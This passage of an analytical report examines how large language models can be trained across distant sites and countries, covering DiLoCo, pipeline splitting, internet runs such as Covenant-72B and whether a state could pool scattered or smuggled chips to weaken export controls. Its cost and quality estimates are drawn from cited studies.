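The short wait proved important in a test with two types of chip. The slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest even before the team added random delays. Waiting for all eight groups kept the system productive only 84% of the time. Proceeding as soon as one group was ready raised this to 100%, but the model's average score on text tests fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Adding the short wait kept productivity at 100% and raised the score to 55.3.

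Google's system exchanges each part of the model every 24 steps, about four times as often as in the H = 100 example, so it needs more bandwidth than the versions that communicate least. Google designed it mainly to keep very large runs going when chips fail, but the same features would help an owner whose sites have different chips or unreliable connections.

### How small can a site be?

In all these versions of DiLoCo, every site must still hold and train the whole model. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter. At four bytes each, these and the parameter itself take 12 bytes, so a 100-billion-parameter model needs 1.2 terabytes. The outer optimiser adds two more numbers per parameter, but a site can keep most of those in ordinary server memory.

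Memory sets only the minimum, because a site also needs enough chips to do a worthwhile share of the work. The last column below assumes that eight equal sites complete the run in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The 100-billion-parameter example assumes training on 2 trillion tokens of text.

| Model | Memory at 12 bytes per parameter | H100s needed to hold it | H100s per site for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
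| 100-billion-parameter example | 1.2 TB | 15 | about 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.1 TB | 101 | about 130 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.9 TB | 61 | about 1,500 |

A site also needs memory for gradients and intermediate results, though storing some numbers at lower precision saves space. A typical order of 200 to 300 H100s could hold DeepSeek-V3 in this form, but the 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities bought could not, even if they were all H100s in one building.

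Using more sites would reduce each one's share of the work, but with diminishing returns. When Douillard and colleagues went from eight sites to 64, with the same number of steps at each, total computing rose eightfold but perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96. They tested a very small model, and the best number of sites may be different for a large one, but the results suggest that a developer should not expect hundreds of tiny sites to replace a few substantial ones.

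### Splitting the model between sites

A site too small to hold the whole model could hold some of its layers. With four sites, the first would run the first quarter of the layers and send the results, known as activations, to the second, and so on. The gradients would then travel in the opposite direction. This is called pipeline parallelism, and developers already use it inside data centres. For the 100-billion-parameter model, each site would need about 300 GB for its share of the parameters and AdamW's records, which fits in one eight-chip H100 server.

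The sites would have to communicate during every step. A model of this size might represent each token by about 10,000 numbers, or 20 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Four sites with 100 H100s each could process about 2.6 million tokens in ten seconds. In that time, they would have to send 53 GB forward and another 53 GB back across each boundary, or about 42 Gbit/s each way. This is much less than the 240 Gbit/s needed to exchange every gradient, but 17 times as much as DiLoCo needs with H = 100.

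Pipeline traffic depends on the amount of text and how many numbers are sent between sites for each token, not directly on the total number of parameters, so it grows more slowly than the model. The drawback is delay, because each site must wait for the previous one to finish with a piece of text before starting on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours splitting the model across sites when bandwidth is scarce and using whole copies when delays are the main problem.

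Compressing activations is harder than compressing DiLoCo's updates. When several sites send updates, their rounding errors partly cancel when the updates are averaged. In a pipeline, each site uses the previous site's output as its input, so an error passes through all the remaining layers and distorts the gradients sent back, as *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains.

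*ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that moving a pipeline from a data-centre network to a 1 Gbit/s connection would require compressing its traffic roughly 300-fold. Larger models may need less compression, because computing grows faster than traffic as a model gets wider. The researchers, who work for the company Macrocosmos AI, add small trainable layers on both sides of each boundary between pipeline stages, one to shrink the activations before sending and the other to restore them on arrival.

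Aboudib and colleagues report 128-fold compression without a significant slowdown in learning. That would reduce the 42 Gbit/s in the example to 0.33 Gbit/s. But their main comparison was with an uncompressed model trained with AdamW. They also found that Muon, a newer optimiser that learned faster in their tests, produces activations that are harder to compress.

An owner could also combine the two approaches by having nearby sites share one copy of the model through a pipeline and distant groups of sites merge their copies with DiLoCo. Qi and colleagues use a similar arrangement, but their pipelines stay inside each cluster, so every cluster holds a full copy.

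### Generating answers and training data

Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the answers that the developer scores. A chip that only generates answers does not calculate gradients, so it only needs to receive the current parameters and send back text. At four bytes a token, 100,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each come to 4 GB, compared with the 300 GB that each site sends in one DiLoCo exchange.

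The sites can also be much smaller. Generation needs the parameters but not AdamW's records, so the 100-billion-parameter model takes 200 GB plus some working memory, which fits on one server with eight H100s. The servers can run at different speeds, and if one fails, the others continue.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a system that trains one model using scattered computers, some with consumer-grade chips. These computers do most of the computing by generating answers, which other computers check for tampering. A separate group of computers trains the model on the checked answers and sends out new parameters while generation continues.

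Sending out the new parameters can still take a lot of bandwidth. Sending one 200 GB copy an hour requires 0.44 Gbit/s at each site, but sending one every ten minutes requires 2.7 Gbit/s, slightly more than DiLoCo with H = 100. Developers can reduce this by letting sites use slightly old parameters for a while, although answers from a version that is too old are less useful for training. In *AuroraRL* (2026), the trainer sends only the changes, because each update alters relatively few parameters.

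In *ECHO-2* (2026), sites pass the parameters along chains, so the trainer doesn't have to send a copy to each site. A trainer with a 10 Gbit/s connection could supply ten chains of sites with 1 Gbit/s connections.

Generating synthetic data, which is text a model writes to train other models, needs even less communication. A site can download a finished model once, generate text for months and send back only the results. Sber's 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text would come to about 22 terabytes, which a 1 Gbit/s line could carry in two days.

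Neither task replaces pre-training, because a model must already be fairly capable before its answers are worth learning from. A laboratory can start from an open model, as several Russian groups have done. To train one from scratch, it still needs either a large cluster or several sites, each able to hold the whole model unless the laboratory splits the model between them.

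## What does training across sites and countries cost in speed and quality?

A developer that splits a training run between sites can lose computing power in three ways. Chips sit idle while data travels between the sites. The model learns less from the same amount of computing, because its copies diverge between merges. And if the sites have different chips, or some chips fail, other chips may have to wait. Researchers have measured each loss, though rarely in the same experiment, and some of the best-known figures come from simulations.

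### The largest runs over the internet

In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers that companies and individuals contributed from around the world, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024). Training on a trillion tokens took about 6e22 FLOP. At its peak the run used 14 servers with eight H100s each.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run about eight times larger, in which the company Covenant AI trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. This took about 4.8e23 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join and earn rewards through a blockchain. Up to 20 participants contributed to each merge, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The paper does not give their locations.

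The table compares these models with models trained in a single cluster. It also includes Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research trained over the internet. The FLOP figures use the six-FLOP rule. The scores are percentages from tests that Lidin and colleagues ran the same way for every model.

| Model | Where trained | FLOP | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
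| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6.0e22 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 8.4e22 | 45.1 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
| Consilience (first run) | Internet | 2.9e23 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8e23 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 5.5e23 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 8.4e23 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than the two large single-cluster models on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, and slightly lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. These results are encouraging for training over the internet, but they don't isolate the effect of distance because, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, the models used different text and training recipes. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and better training text could easily add a few points.

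Such runs can also go badly. Consilience scored below INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests in the paper, despite using nearly five times as much computing, and its 24.2% on MMLU is no better than guessing. It used a different method, in which the sites exchange compressed updates at every step. Either that method or its training text could be the cause.

### Time spent waiting

Ordinary training would be far too slow over home internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a run like DeepSeek-V3's would take 5,000 years if each participant could upload only 60 megabits a second. INTELLECT-1 avoided most of this delay by using DiLoCo with 100 steps between merges and sending 8-bit values. Its servers trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged data for 8.3 minutes, so they spent 82% of the time computing.

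Lidin and colleagues report a pause of only 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values and rounded those to two bits, which made each update 146 times smaller than a full one at 32 bits. It kept a record of what it had left out and added this to later updates.

The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the link speeds in the paper, 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Even after compression, an update for this model is about 2 GB. Uploading it would take over two minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take about ten. The chips would then compute less than 70% of the time. Either the real connections were faster, or the limits applied to each chip rather than to the whole server.

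Covenant's utilisation was only about 22%, judging by the amount of text each participant processed per round, so the 94.5% figure does not mean that the chips ran at nearly full speed. Meta achieved roughly twice that utilisation with Llama 3.1 405B. Some of the difference may come from fitting a 72-billion-parameter model on a single server, which forced participants to keep moving records in and out of the chips' memory.

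Waiting can almost disappear on faster links, and the best evidence comes from Google. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits a second (Gbit/s). Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight groups in one data centre, because each exchange finished within the time of a single training step.

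Douillard reports that ordinary training over the same links was more than 20 times slower, while *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that it was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning ordinary training across regions would have reserved more bandwidth. Neither source gives the number of tokens or compares the finished model with one trained at a single site, so the run is evidence about speed but not quality.

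Google also reported a bandwidth of 0.84 Gbit/s for its method, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training. Both figures come from a simulation of training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with one-second steps and chips busy 95% of the time.

Adding sites doesn't have to increase waiting time much. If n sites average their updates in a ring, each sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of one update, which is 1 for two sites, 1.75 for eight and never more than 2. But in Covenant's system every participant downloads everyone else's update, so if the number of participants grew from 20 to 100, each would download about five times as much.

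If each site keeps the same chips, training a larger model leaves the share of time spent waiting for transfers between sites about the same, because computing per step and data per exchange grow together. If the owner adds chips to finish the larger run on the same schedule, the computing time between exchanges shrinks while the transfers take longer. By Epoch AI's formula, doubling the model size this way makes the ratio of waiting time to computing time about 3.2 times as large.

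### Lower quality for the same computing

Measuring the loss of quality requires training the same model on the same amount of text both ways. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, did this at Google for seven model sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They merged the copies every 30 steps and searched for the best settings for each method. The training was real, but they calculated the network delays rather than placing the copies in distant data centres.

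The table shows how much higher or lower the model's prediction error was than with ordinary training.

| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty rises with the number of copies and falls as the model grows. With two copies, it disappeared by 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues used this pattern to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, and report that DiLoCo beat ordinary training as predicted. They trained the larger model on 200 billion tokens, which took about 1.2e22 FLOP.

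DiLoCo also beats ordinary training with only one copy, which involves no splitting, because its second optimiser helps in its own right. A developer with a single large site could use that optimiser too, so one-copy DiLoCo is a stronger baseline. Compared with it, the 2.4-billion-parameter model's error was 1.5% higher with eight copies and 0.3% higher with two.

Error falls slowly as compute increases, so even a gap of 1.1% takes a lot of compute to close: about 25% more, judging by the ordinary runs with 1.3 and 2.4 billion parameters. Epoch AI uses a rounder figure from the same study and assumes that going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites has the same effect, 64 sites need 2.25 times the compute of one site, and 10,000 need six times.

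The figure for 10,000 sites is extrapolated from experiments with at most eight copies. It could be too high for large models, since the penalty shrank with every increase in model size that Charles and colleagues tested. It could also be too low, because nobody has shown that thousands of copies merge as well as a few. In Douillard's original DiLoCo tests, increasing the number of copies from eight to 64 brought almost no gain.

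Google's 2026 tests support the view that training with eight copies reduces quality only slightly. The first row below is from the smallest model, and the last is from the run that used the most compute, about 3e22 FLOP. Scores are averages over seven text tests and seven image tests.

| Parameters and tokens | Text: ordinary | Text: eight groups | Images: ordinary | Images: eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
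| 2 billion, 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 9 billion, 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 5 billion, 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |

Differences this small could be chance. With 16 groups instead of eight, the 2-billion-parameter model's text score barely changed, but its image score fell from 37.6 to 33.6. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* suggests that larger models and more training text would reduce this drop. Longer training helped with eight groups. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the same model scored 64.9 on text, against 64.5 for ordinary training.

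Heavy compression can do much more damage than splitting. When Google cut the values its groups exchanged from 16 bits to 4, the error rose by 0.09%, but cutting them to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Covenant also used 2-bit values, but it carried what compression removed into later updates, which probably explains why its model still learned. Progress stalled late in the run until the team reduced the size of each merged update by about a third.

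The main evidence from the Chinese telecoms industry is less favourable. The 107-billion-parameter model that Qi and colleagues trained had an error nearly 8% higher than with ordinary training, mostly because of compression. This is seven times the gap that Charles and colleagues found for eight copies of a much smaller model. No Chinese operator or laboratory seems to have published comparable results for a complete training run across distant data centres.

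### Mixed and failing hardware

The disruption from chip failures is the one problem that splitting training can reduce. In ordinary training, one broken chip can stop all the others until the operator removes it from the run. When groups of chips train separately, a failure stops only one group, so with more groups, each failure affects a smaller share of the chips.

Google simulated this with clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. The table shows how much of the cluster's time went into useful training. The ordinary system in this comparison can drop broken servers and keep training.

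| Chips simulated | Ordinary | 2 groups | 8 groups | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 70% | 88% | 93% |

The failure rate is high. Meta's interruptions while training Llama 3.1 405B amount to one per chip every 5.8 years. At that rate, ordinary training on a few thousand chips loses little time to failures, so an owner of that many would gain little. Model size matters only indirectly, because a larger model usually needs more chips, which makes failures more frequent.

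Google tested whether failures also harm the model by removing chips from real training runs in the pattern that the simulation predicted. The 5-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 on text both with the failures predicted for 1.2 million chips and with no failures.

Mixed hardware is a more likely problem for an owner who buys chips in separate lots. In Google's test, groups of chips differed in speed by about 18%, and waiting only briefly for the slower groups removed the resulting losses. But an A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, and Google has not published a test with such a large difference.

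In a related experiment, Google added chips for only part of a run. It started with four groups of chips and used up to 16 for half of the total computing. With 16 groups, training took 62% of the original time, almost exactly what perfect use of the extra chips would give. Ordinary training with the same extra chips took 80%. When the number of groups only doubled, ordinary training was no faster, because moving the model to the new chips took as much time as they saved.

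Runs that are open to strangers also don't use all the work that participants submit. On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each of Covenant's rounds, but only 16.9 of them counted. Nearly a third of the submitted work went unused because the system keeps some participants in reserve in case others drop out, and rejects updates that look copied or harmful.

### Companies that join their own campuses

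*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects that train over the internet from large companies that spread one run over several of their own clusters. The companies have gone much further. Kryś, Sharma and Egan name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* adds the first Gemini, and cites the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft has made deals worth more than $10 billion for fibre to connect its data centres.

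With enough private fibre, a company may not need DiLoCo. Nvidia claims to have trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart at more than 96% of the normal speed, according to Aigazine, a technology news site. Nvidia sells networking equipment, and its figure measures speed but does not show that it completed a full training run this way. Google and OpenAI have not published how much speed or quality they lost by using several sites.

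A state falls somewhere between these companies and Covenant's participants. It is much closer to Google if it controls the national telecoms network and keeps its chips in a few large domestic data centres. Chips in small private lots or rented data centres abroad would have to communicate more like Covenant's did. But a state would not need to pay strangers or check their work for fraud, so it would avoid some of Covenant's losses.

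### How far could it scale?

Covenant-72B is the largest training run over the internet with published results. It used 4.8e23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the 5e26 that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest centralised run with a public estimate. The gap is smaller for runs across sites linked by private fibre. Google has probably completed one about 40 times the size of Covenant's, since Epoch AI groups Gemini 1.0 Ultra with models of around 2e25 FLOP.

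Epoch AI's projection for internet training starts from INTELLECT-1. Sending 4-bit values instead of 8-bit ones, and only a quarter of them, would let the same connections handle a model eight times larger. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to model size, so compute would rise 64-fold. Sending data while training continues could double the model's size again and quadruple compute. Together, these changes would bring the total to about 1.5e25 FLOP. Epoch AI expects these methods to reduce quality somewhat and warns that not all of them will work at scale.

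Epoch AI thinks a shortage of chips is more likely than bandwidth to limit such projects. It estimates how many chips they could attract by comparing them with two very different networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once reached 2.43e18 FLOP a second. At that speed, a training network would perform about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre drawing about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3e27 FLOP.

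| Run or projection | FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 5-billion-parameter quality test | 3e22 | Completed, with simulated failures |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6e22 | Completed over the internet |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8e23 | Completed over the internet |
| Network as fast as Folding@home, for 100 days | 2e25 | Extrapolated |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | Completed centrally; size estimated |
| Network as costly as Bitcoin's | 3e27 | Extrapolated |

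Neither Folding@home nor Bitcoin is a close comparison for decentralised training. Folding@home gives each volunteer a separate piece of work, whereas training participants must keep merging their work into one model, and most home computers could not hold a large model. If a network as fast as Folding@home had 10,000 members, Epoch AI's sixfold penalty would cut its 2e25 FLOP to the equivalent of about 3.5e24 FLOP at one site. Bitcoin's $30 billion shows how much money a decentralised network can attract, but mining machines cannot train language models, so investors would have to spend that sum again on AI chips.

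The starting point is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, runs at 9e17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. The batch sizes in the Covenant paper imply about 8e16 FLOP per second for 20 participants, nearly 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

The compute used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts they will this decade. Covenant-72B, an internet run that finished after that forecast, did not continue the 20-fold growth. Its compute was within the range of 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP that Epoch AI gave for earlier internet runs.

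Epoch AI thinks much larger runs are possible for companies with their own campuses. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. At the same compute per gigawatt as Epoch AI's one-gigawatt example, the run would use about 3e28 FLOP, some 60 times as much as Grok 4's training. Nobody has attempted a run like this, and Epoch AI expects developers to build single data centres of several gigawatts first.

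## Could a state pool scattered chips into one large training run?

China could probably pool scattered chips into one large training run. Researchers at a Chinese military university and a government-backed laboratory have already trained a 100-billion-parameter model across nine separate clusters. But there is no publicly known case of China or any other restricted state doing this with smuggled or rented chips. Pooling wastes part of the chips' computing power, so it makes most sense for a state that cannot gather enough chips in one place.

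### How much computing could a pool supply?

At 40% utilisation, one H100 supplies about 3.1e21 FLOP in 90 days. The table below multiplies this by the number of chips in three pools: 15,000 H100-equivalents spread evenly over 20 sites, 50,000 over five sites, and the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Nobody knows how many sites the smuggled chips occupy, so the table uses 300, which gives each site 2,200 chips, the median size of the known cases. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while these totals are for 16-bit training, but the relative speeds of the A100, H100 and B200 are the same at both precisions.

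The table then applies three estimates of the efficiency lost when chips are far apart. The lowest comes from the run across nine clusters. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Di-PS* that exchanging data took about 6% of the training time. Counting only this loss assumes that a pooled model learns as well as one trained at a single site. Google found this to be nearly true with eight groups of chips.

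The middle estimate uses Epoch AI's rule that every eightfold increase in the number of sites is equivalent to dividing the compute by 1.5. For n sites, the divisor is 1.5 raised to the power log(n)/log(8), which is 1.4 for five sites, 1.8 for 20 and 3.0 for 300.

The highest estimated losses come from a simulator that Rahman built at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and described in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). It multiplies together separate losses from merging copies of the model rarely, compressing the updates, and averaging copies that have learned from different text. The averaging usually causes the largest loss. Overall efficiency ranges from about 80% with two sites to 15% with hundreds, and the trend in Rahman's results implies 66% for five sites, 43% for 20 and 19% for 300.

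| Pool (H100-equivalents) | No losses | 6% lost time only | Epoch AI's rule | Rahman's simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 over 20 sites | 4.6e25 | 4.3e25 | 2.6e25 | 2.0e25 |
| 50,000 over 5 sites | 1.5e26 | 1.4e26 | 1.1e26 | 1.0e26 |
| 660,000 over 300 sites | 2.0e27 | 1.9e27 | 6.7e26 | 3.9e26 |

Rahman cites Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 6.6e25 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The pool of 15,000 could roughly match GPT-4's training compute and perhaps that of Llama 3.1 405B (3.8e25, July 2024). The pool of 50,000 would exceed GPT-5's but reach only 20% to 30% of the 5e26 estimated for Grok 4 (July 2025). All the smuggled chips would supply 0.8 to 3.8 times Grok 4's total.

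The number of smuggled chips is as uncertain as the penalty. Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million chips widens the estimate for that pool to between 1.7e26 and 4.6e27 FLOP. Training compute is also an imperfect guide to a model's ability. GPT-5 took much less compute to train than Grok 4, and Rahman cites an estimate that better methods triple the efficiency of pre-training every year, so a 2026 model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 should be considerably better than GPT-4.

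A state could also train for longer than 90 days. The longest sensible run depends on how quickly chips, methods and budgets improve, because a developer that starts later with better chips and methods and a larger budget can overtake a slow run. Rahman puts the limit at about 4.5 months at current rates, and training for that long would raise every total in the table by half. A state that can't get newer chips has less to gain by waiting, so it might reasonably train even longer.

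### The run across nine Chinese clusters

Li and colleagues describe the closest known example of such a pool. They work at China's National University of Defense Technology, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a Singapore university. They trained their model on 2.3 trillion tokens over 33 days, using up to 10,112 AI chips whose maker they do not name. By the six-FLOP rule, the run took about 1.4e24 FLOP. That is nearly three times as much as Covenant-72B, the largest known run over the internet, but less than half as much as DeepSeek-V3. Together, the chips have the same peak speed as about 3,300 H100s.

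The system uses a form of DiLoCo in which 16 ordinary servers hold the shared model. Each cluster trained alone for about two hours, sent its parameters to the servers, waited while they updated the model, and downloaded the result. Sending, waiting and downloading took most clusters a little over seven minutes on links of 10 to 25 gigabits a second (Gbit/s).

Those seven minutes account for the 6% loss, but the run fell much further short of the chips' peak speed. All nine clusters running at peak speed for the full 33 days could have performed 9.3e24 FLOP, and the run achieved about 15% of that, partly because clusters joined and left along the way. If a state also got 15% instead of 40%, and lost as much as Rahman's simulator predicts, the 50,000-chip pool would supply about as much compute as was used to train Llama 3.1 405B. At those rates, all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would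 supply less than a third of the compute used to train Grok 4.

The finished model scored 81.4% on MMLU, between Llama 3.1 70B (79.3%) and Llama 3.1 405B (84.4%). Li and colleagues did not train the same model in a single cluster, so these scores don't show how much pooling lowered its quality. They did compare the two methods on a 14-billion-parameter model with 16 simulated clusters. The pooled version scored about one point lower on MMLU and two points lower on a reading test, but three points higher on a reasoning test.

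The run shows that Chinese institutions can operate a pool of thousands of chips for a month, but nothing in the paper suggests that the nine clusters contained smuggled chips or rented foreign ones.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

**Mixed chips.** In the nine-cluster run, the fastest chips had 2.3 times the peak speed of the slowest. To handle this gap, the system let each cluster merge its updates when ready, weighted them by how much text the cluster had processed, and rejected unusual ones. Simpler asynchronous training failed in the team's tests even when the clusters' speeds differed by 10% or less. When speeds differed more than a hundredfold, the slowest clusters' updates arrived so late that the system discarded them.

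Mixing chip types within one site is harder, because the chips have to work together at every step. *H2* (2025) describes training a 100-billion-parameter model on more than 1,000 chips of different types. The team had to write a common software interface and a communication library, then divide the model so that each type had a suitable share of the work. A state could avoid most of this engineering by keeping only one type of chip at each site.

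A site with 750 H100s has 60 terabytes of chip memory, far more than the 4.9 terabytes needed to train Llama 3.1 405B at 12 bytes per parameter. A site with only a few dozen chips may not have enough. An owner of many such sites may have to train a model that is too small for its computing budget, which wastes much of that budget. In Rahman's simulation of very small sites, 1e26 FLOP produced a model only as good as one trained with 2.1e25 FLOP at a single site.

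**Links between sites.** Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B across 20 sites with 750 H100s each would require about 5 Gbit/s in each direction at every site, assuming 100 steps between merges, 4-bit values and batches of 16 million tokens. With five sites of 10,000 H100s each, every site would need about 13 Gbit/s, because larger sites finish their steps sooner. Qi and colleagues put the usual speed between separate clusters at 1 Gbit/s or less, so the owner would probably have to pay for faster lines.

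If one of the five large sites were in Malaysia, its 13 Gbit/s of traffic would have to cross China's border. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists cross-border delay among the difficulties of renting. Delay matters less than capacity for pooling, because a signal arrives in a fraction of a second while each exchange lasts minutes. Rahman found that delay had no significant effect. A low-capacity or unreliable line would be a problem, although the other sites could continue while it was down.

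**Failures.** At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1, a pool of 15,000 H100s spread across 20 sites would have about seven failures a day, or about one every three days at each site. New sites may be much less reliable. In the nine-cluster run, 31 of the 41 cluster failures occurred in one recently built cluster.

The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents belong to many owners, who presumably bought them for their own work. If half the chips stayed busy with that work, the pool would supply half as much compute. A state could requisition the busy chips too, but companies would then have fewer chips for running their models and trying out new ideas.

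**Theft and loss of access.** Every site in a DiLoCo run holds a complete copy of the model, so a run across 20 sites gives a thief 20 places to steal it. Adding one rented site abroad to a domestic pool would expose the whole model to the foreign provider, even if that site did little of the work. Losing access to the site would do less damage. If a provider cut off one of 20 equal sites halfway through, the run would lose 2.5% of its planned computing, plus any work that site had done since the last merge.

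### Would a state do better with one site?

A state can move chips that are inside its own borders. Suppose it has 50,000 chips at five sites and 90 days to train the best model it can. By Epoch AI's rule, pooling the chips where they are would waste 27% of their computing, equivalent to leaving them all idle for 24 days. Moving them all to one working data centre would be better if it took less than 24 days. With 20 sites, the move could take up to 40 days and still be worthwhile. Later runs would also avoid the loss.

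The state would need a building ready to receive the chips, with about 60 megawatts of power for the servers in this example. China is relatively well placed to supply that power. Epoch AI notes that some of China's long-distance power lines carry more than 10 gigawatts. Chinese companies can also build large single clusters when they can buy the chips openly. In June 2026, Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model it trained on one cluster of more than 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026).

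If the chips had to stay where they were, the state could connect the sites by fibre and use ordinary training, without DiLoCo's loss of quality. Epoch AI estimates that laying suitable fibre in the United States costs about $60,000 a kilometre. A 1,000-kilometre link would cost about $60 million, or about 5% of the price of 50,000 H100s at $25,000 each. Routes that already have fibre would be cheaper.

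Chinese telecoms operators say they can already pool scattered chips into one large training run. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* describes a test with a 177-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips. The sites, near Beijing and Tianjin, exchanged data over 500 kilometres of fibre at up to 3,200 Gbit/s, and China Telecom claims training ran at 97% to 99% of single-site speed.

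A separate state-funded research network links computing centres in 40 cities. The network's director, Liu Yunjie, claims it is 98% as efficient as a single centre, according to Gizmodo. Liu also told China Daily that training a model of about 100 billion parameters takes more than 500,000 rounds, each lasting about 16 seconds on the network. At that speed, training would take about 93 days. Both operators have an interest in promoting their networks, and their figures measure speed, not the quality of a finished model.

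Li and colleagues nevertheless argue that several smaller clusters are often more practical than one large one. They calculate that connecting 10,000 chips in a single cluster takes about 400 network switches, while splitting them into ten clusters takes 240. More than 98% of language-model jobs use fewer than 100 chips, so small clusters can handle everyday work and be joined for the occasional large run. A state that rarely needs all its chips at once therefore has a good reason to leave them where they are.

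The simplest option abroad is to rent one large cluster. Tom's Hardware says rented capacity is often shared and customers may have to queue, but that a Chinese company able to rent enough systems could train its models without much difficulty. But large leases have needed a licence since November 2026, so this option may soon be open to only a few Chinese companies.

### When would pooling help?

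Pooling adds most when a buyer has many sites of similar size and cannot move the chips to one place. A company with 20 leases of 750 H100s each could not move the chips, because they belong to the providers. By Epoch AI's rule, pooling all 20 leases would give it about 11 times as much useful computing as using one.

Pooling adds much less when one site is far larger than the others. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have about 82,000 H100-equivalents, and the one it discussed renting in Indonesia would have about 16,000. Adding the Indonesian cluster would give ByteDance 20% more chips, but the penalty Epoch AI estimates for splitting a run in two would reduce the gain to only 4%. Google's tests found almost no penalty with two copies of the model, so the real gain could be closer to 20%. ByteDance might still decide the engineering wasn't worth the trouble and use the Indonesian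 chips for something else.

A developer with similar amounts of computing at home and abroad would gain more, up to about 75% if the two sites were equal. It couldn't bring the foreign chips home without smuggling them. But it would have to trust the foreign provider with the model, which matters less if it plans to publish the model anyway.

Pooling also looks promising when owners will not hand over their chips. A state could ask companies and universities for a few weeks of computing time and let them keep the hardware. The nine-cluster system was built for something like this, since clusters could leave the training run when their owners needed them and download the latest model when they returned. Owners might accept this more readily than a requisition, though it would still interrupt their work.

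### Other uses for scattered chips

A state can benefit from scattered chips without pooling them for pre-training. Suppose a laboratory has one cluster of 10,000 chips and uses half of it to answer users' questions. Moving that work to scattered servers would double the computing available for training, without the slowdown of training across distant sites.

Scattered chips can also generate the answers used in reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, generating answers for INTELLECT-2 took four times as much computing as training the model on them. At the same ratio, a central cluster of 5,000 H100s could use another 20,000 elsewhere.

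Epoch AI expects developers to spend much of their future computing on reinforcement learning and on synthetic training data, which small sites can also generate. For most owners of small lots of chips, these uses are more realistic than joining a pre-training run, so smuggled chips are valuable even if nobody pools them.

### Does pooling defeat the controls?

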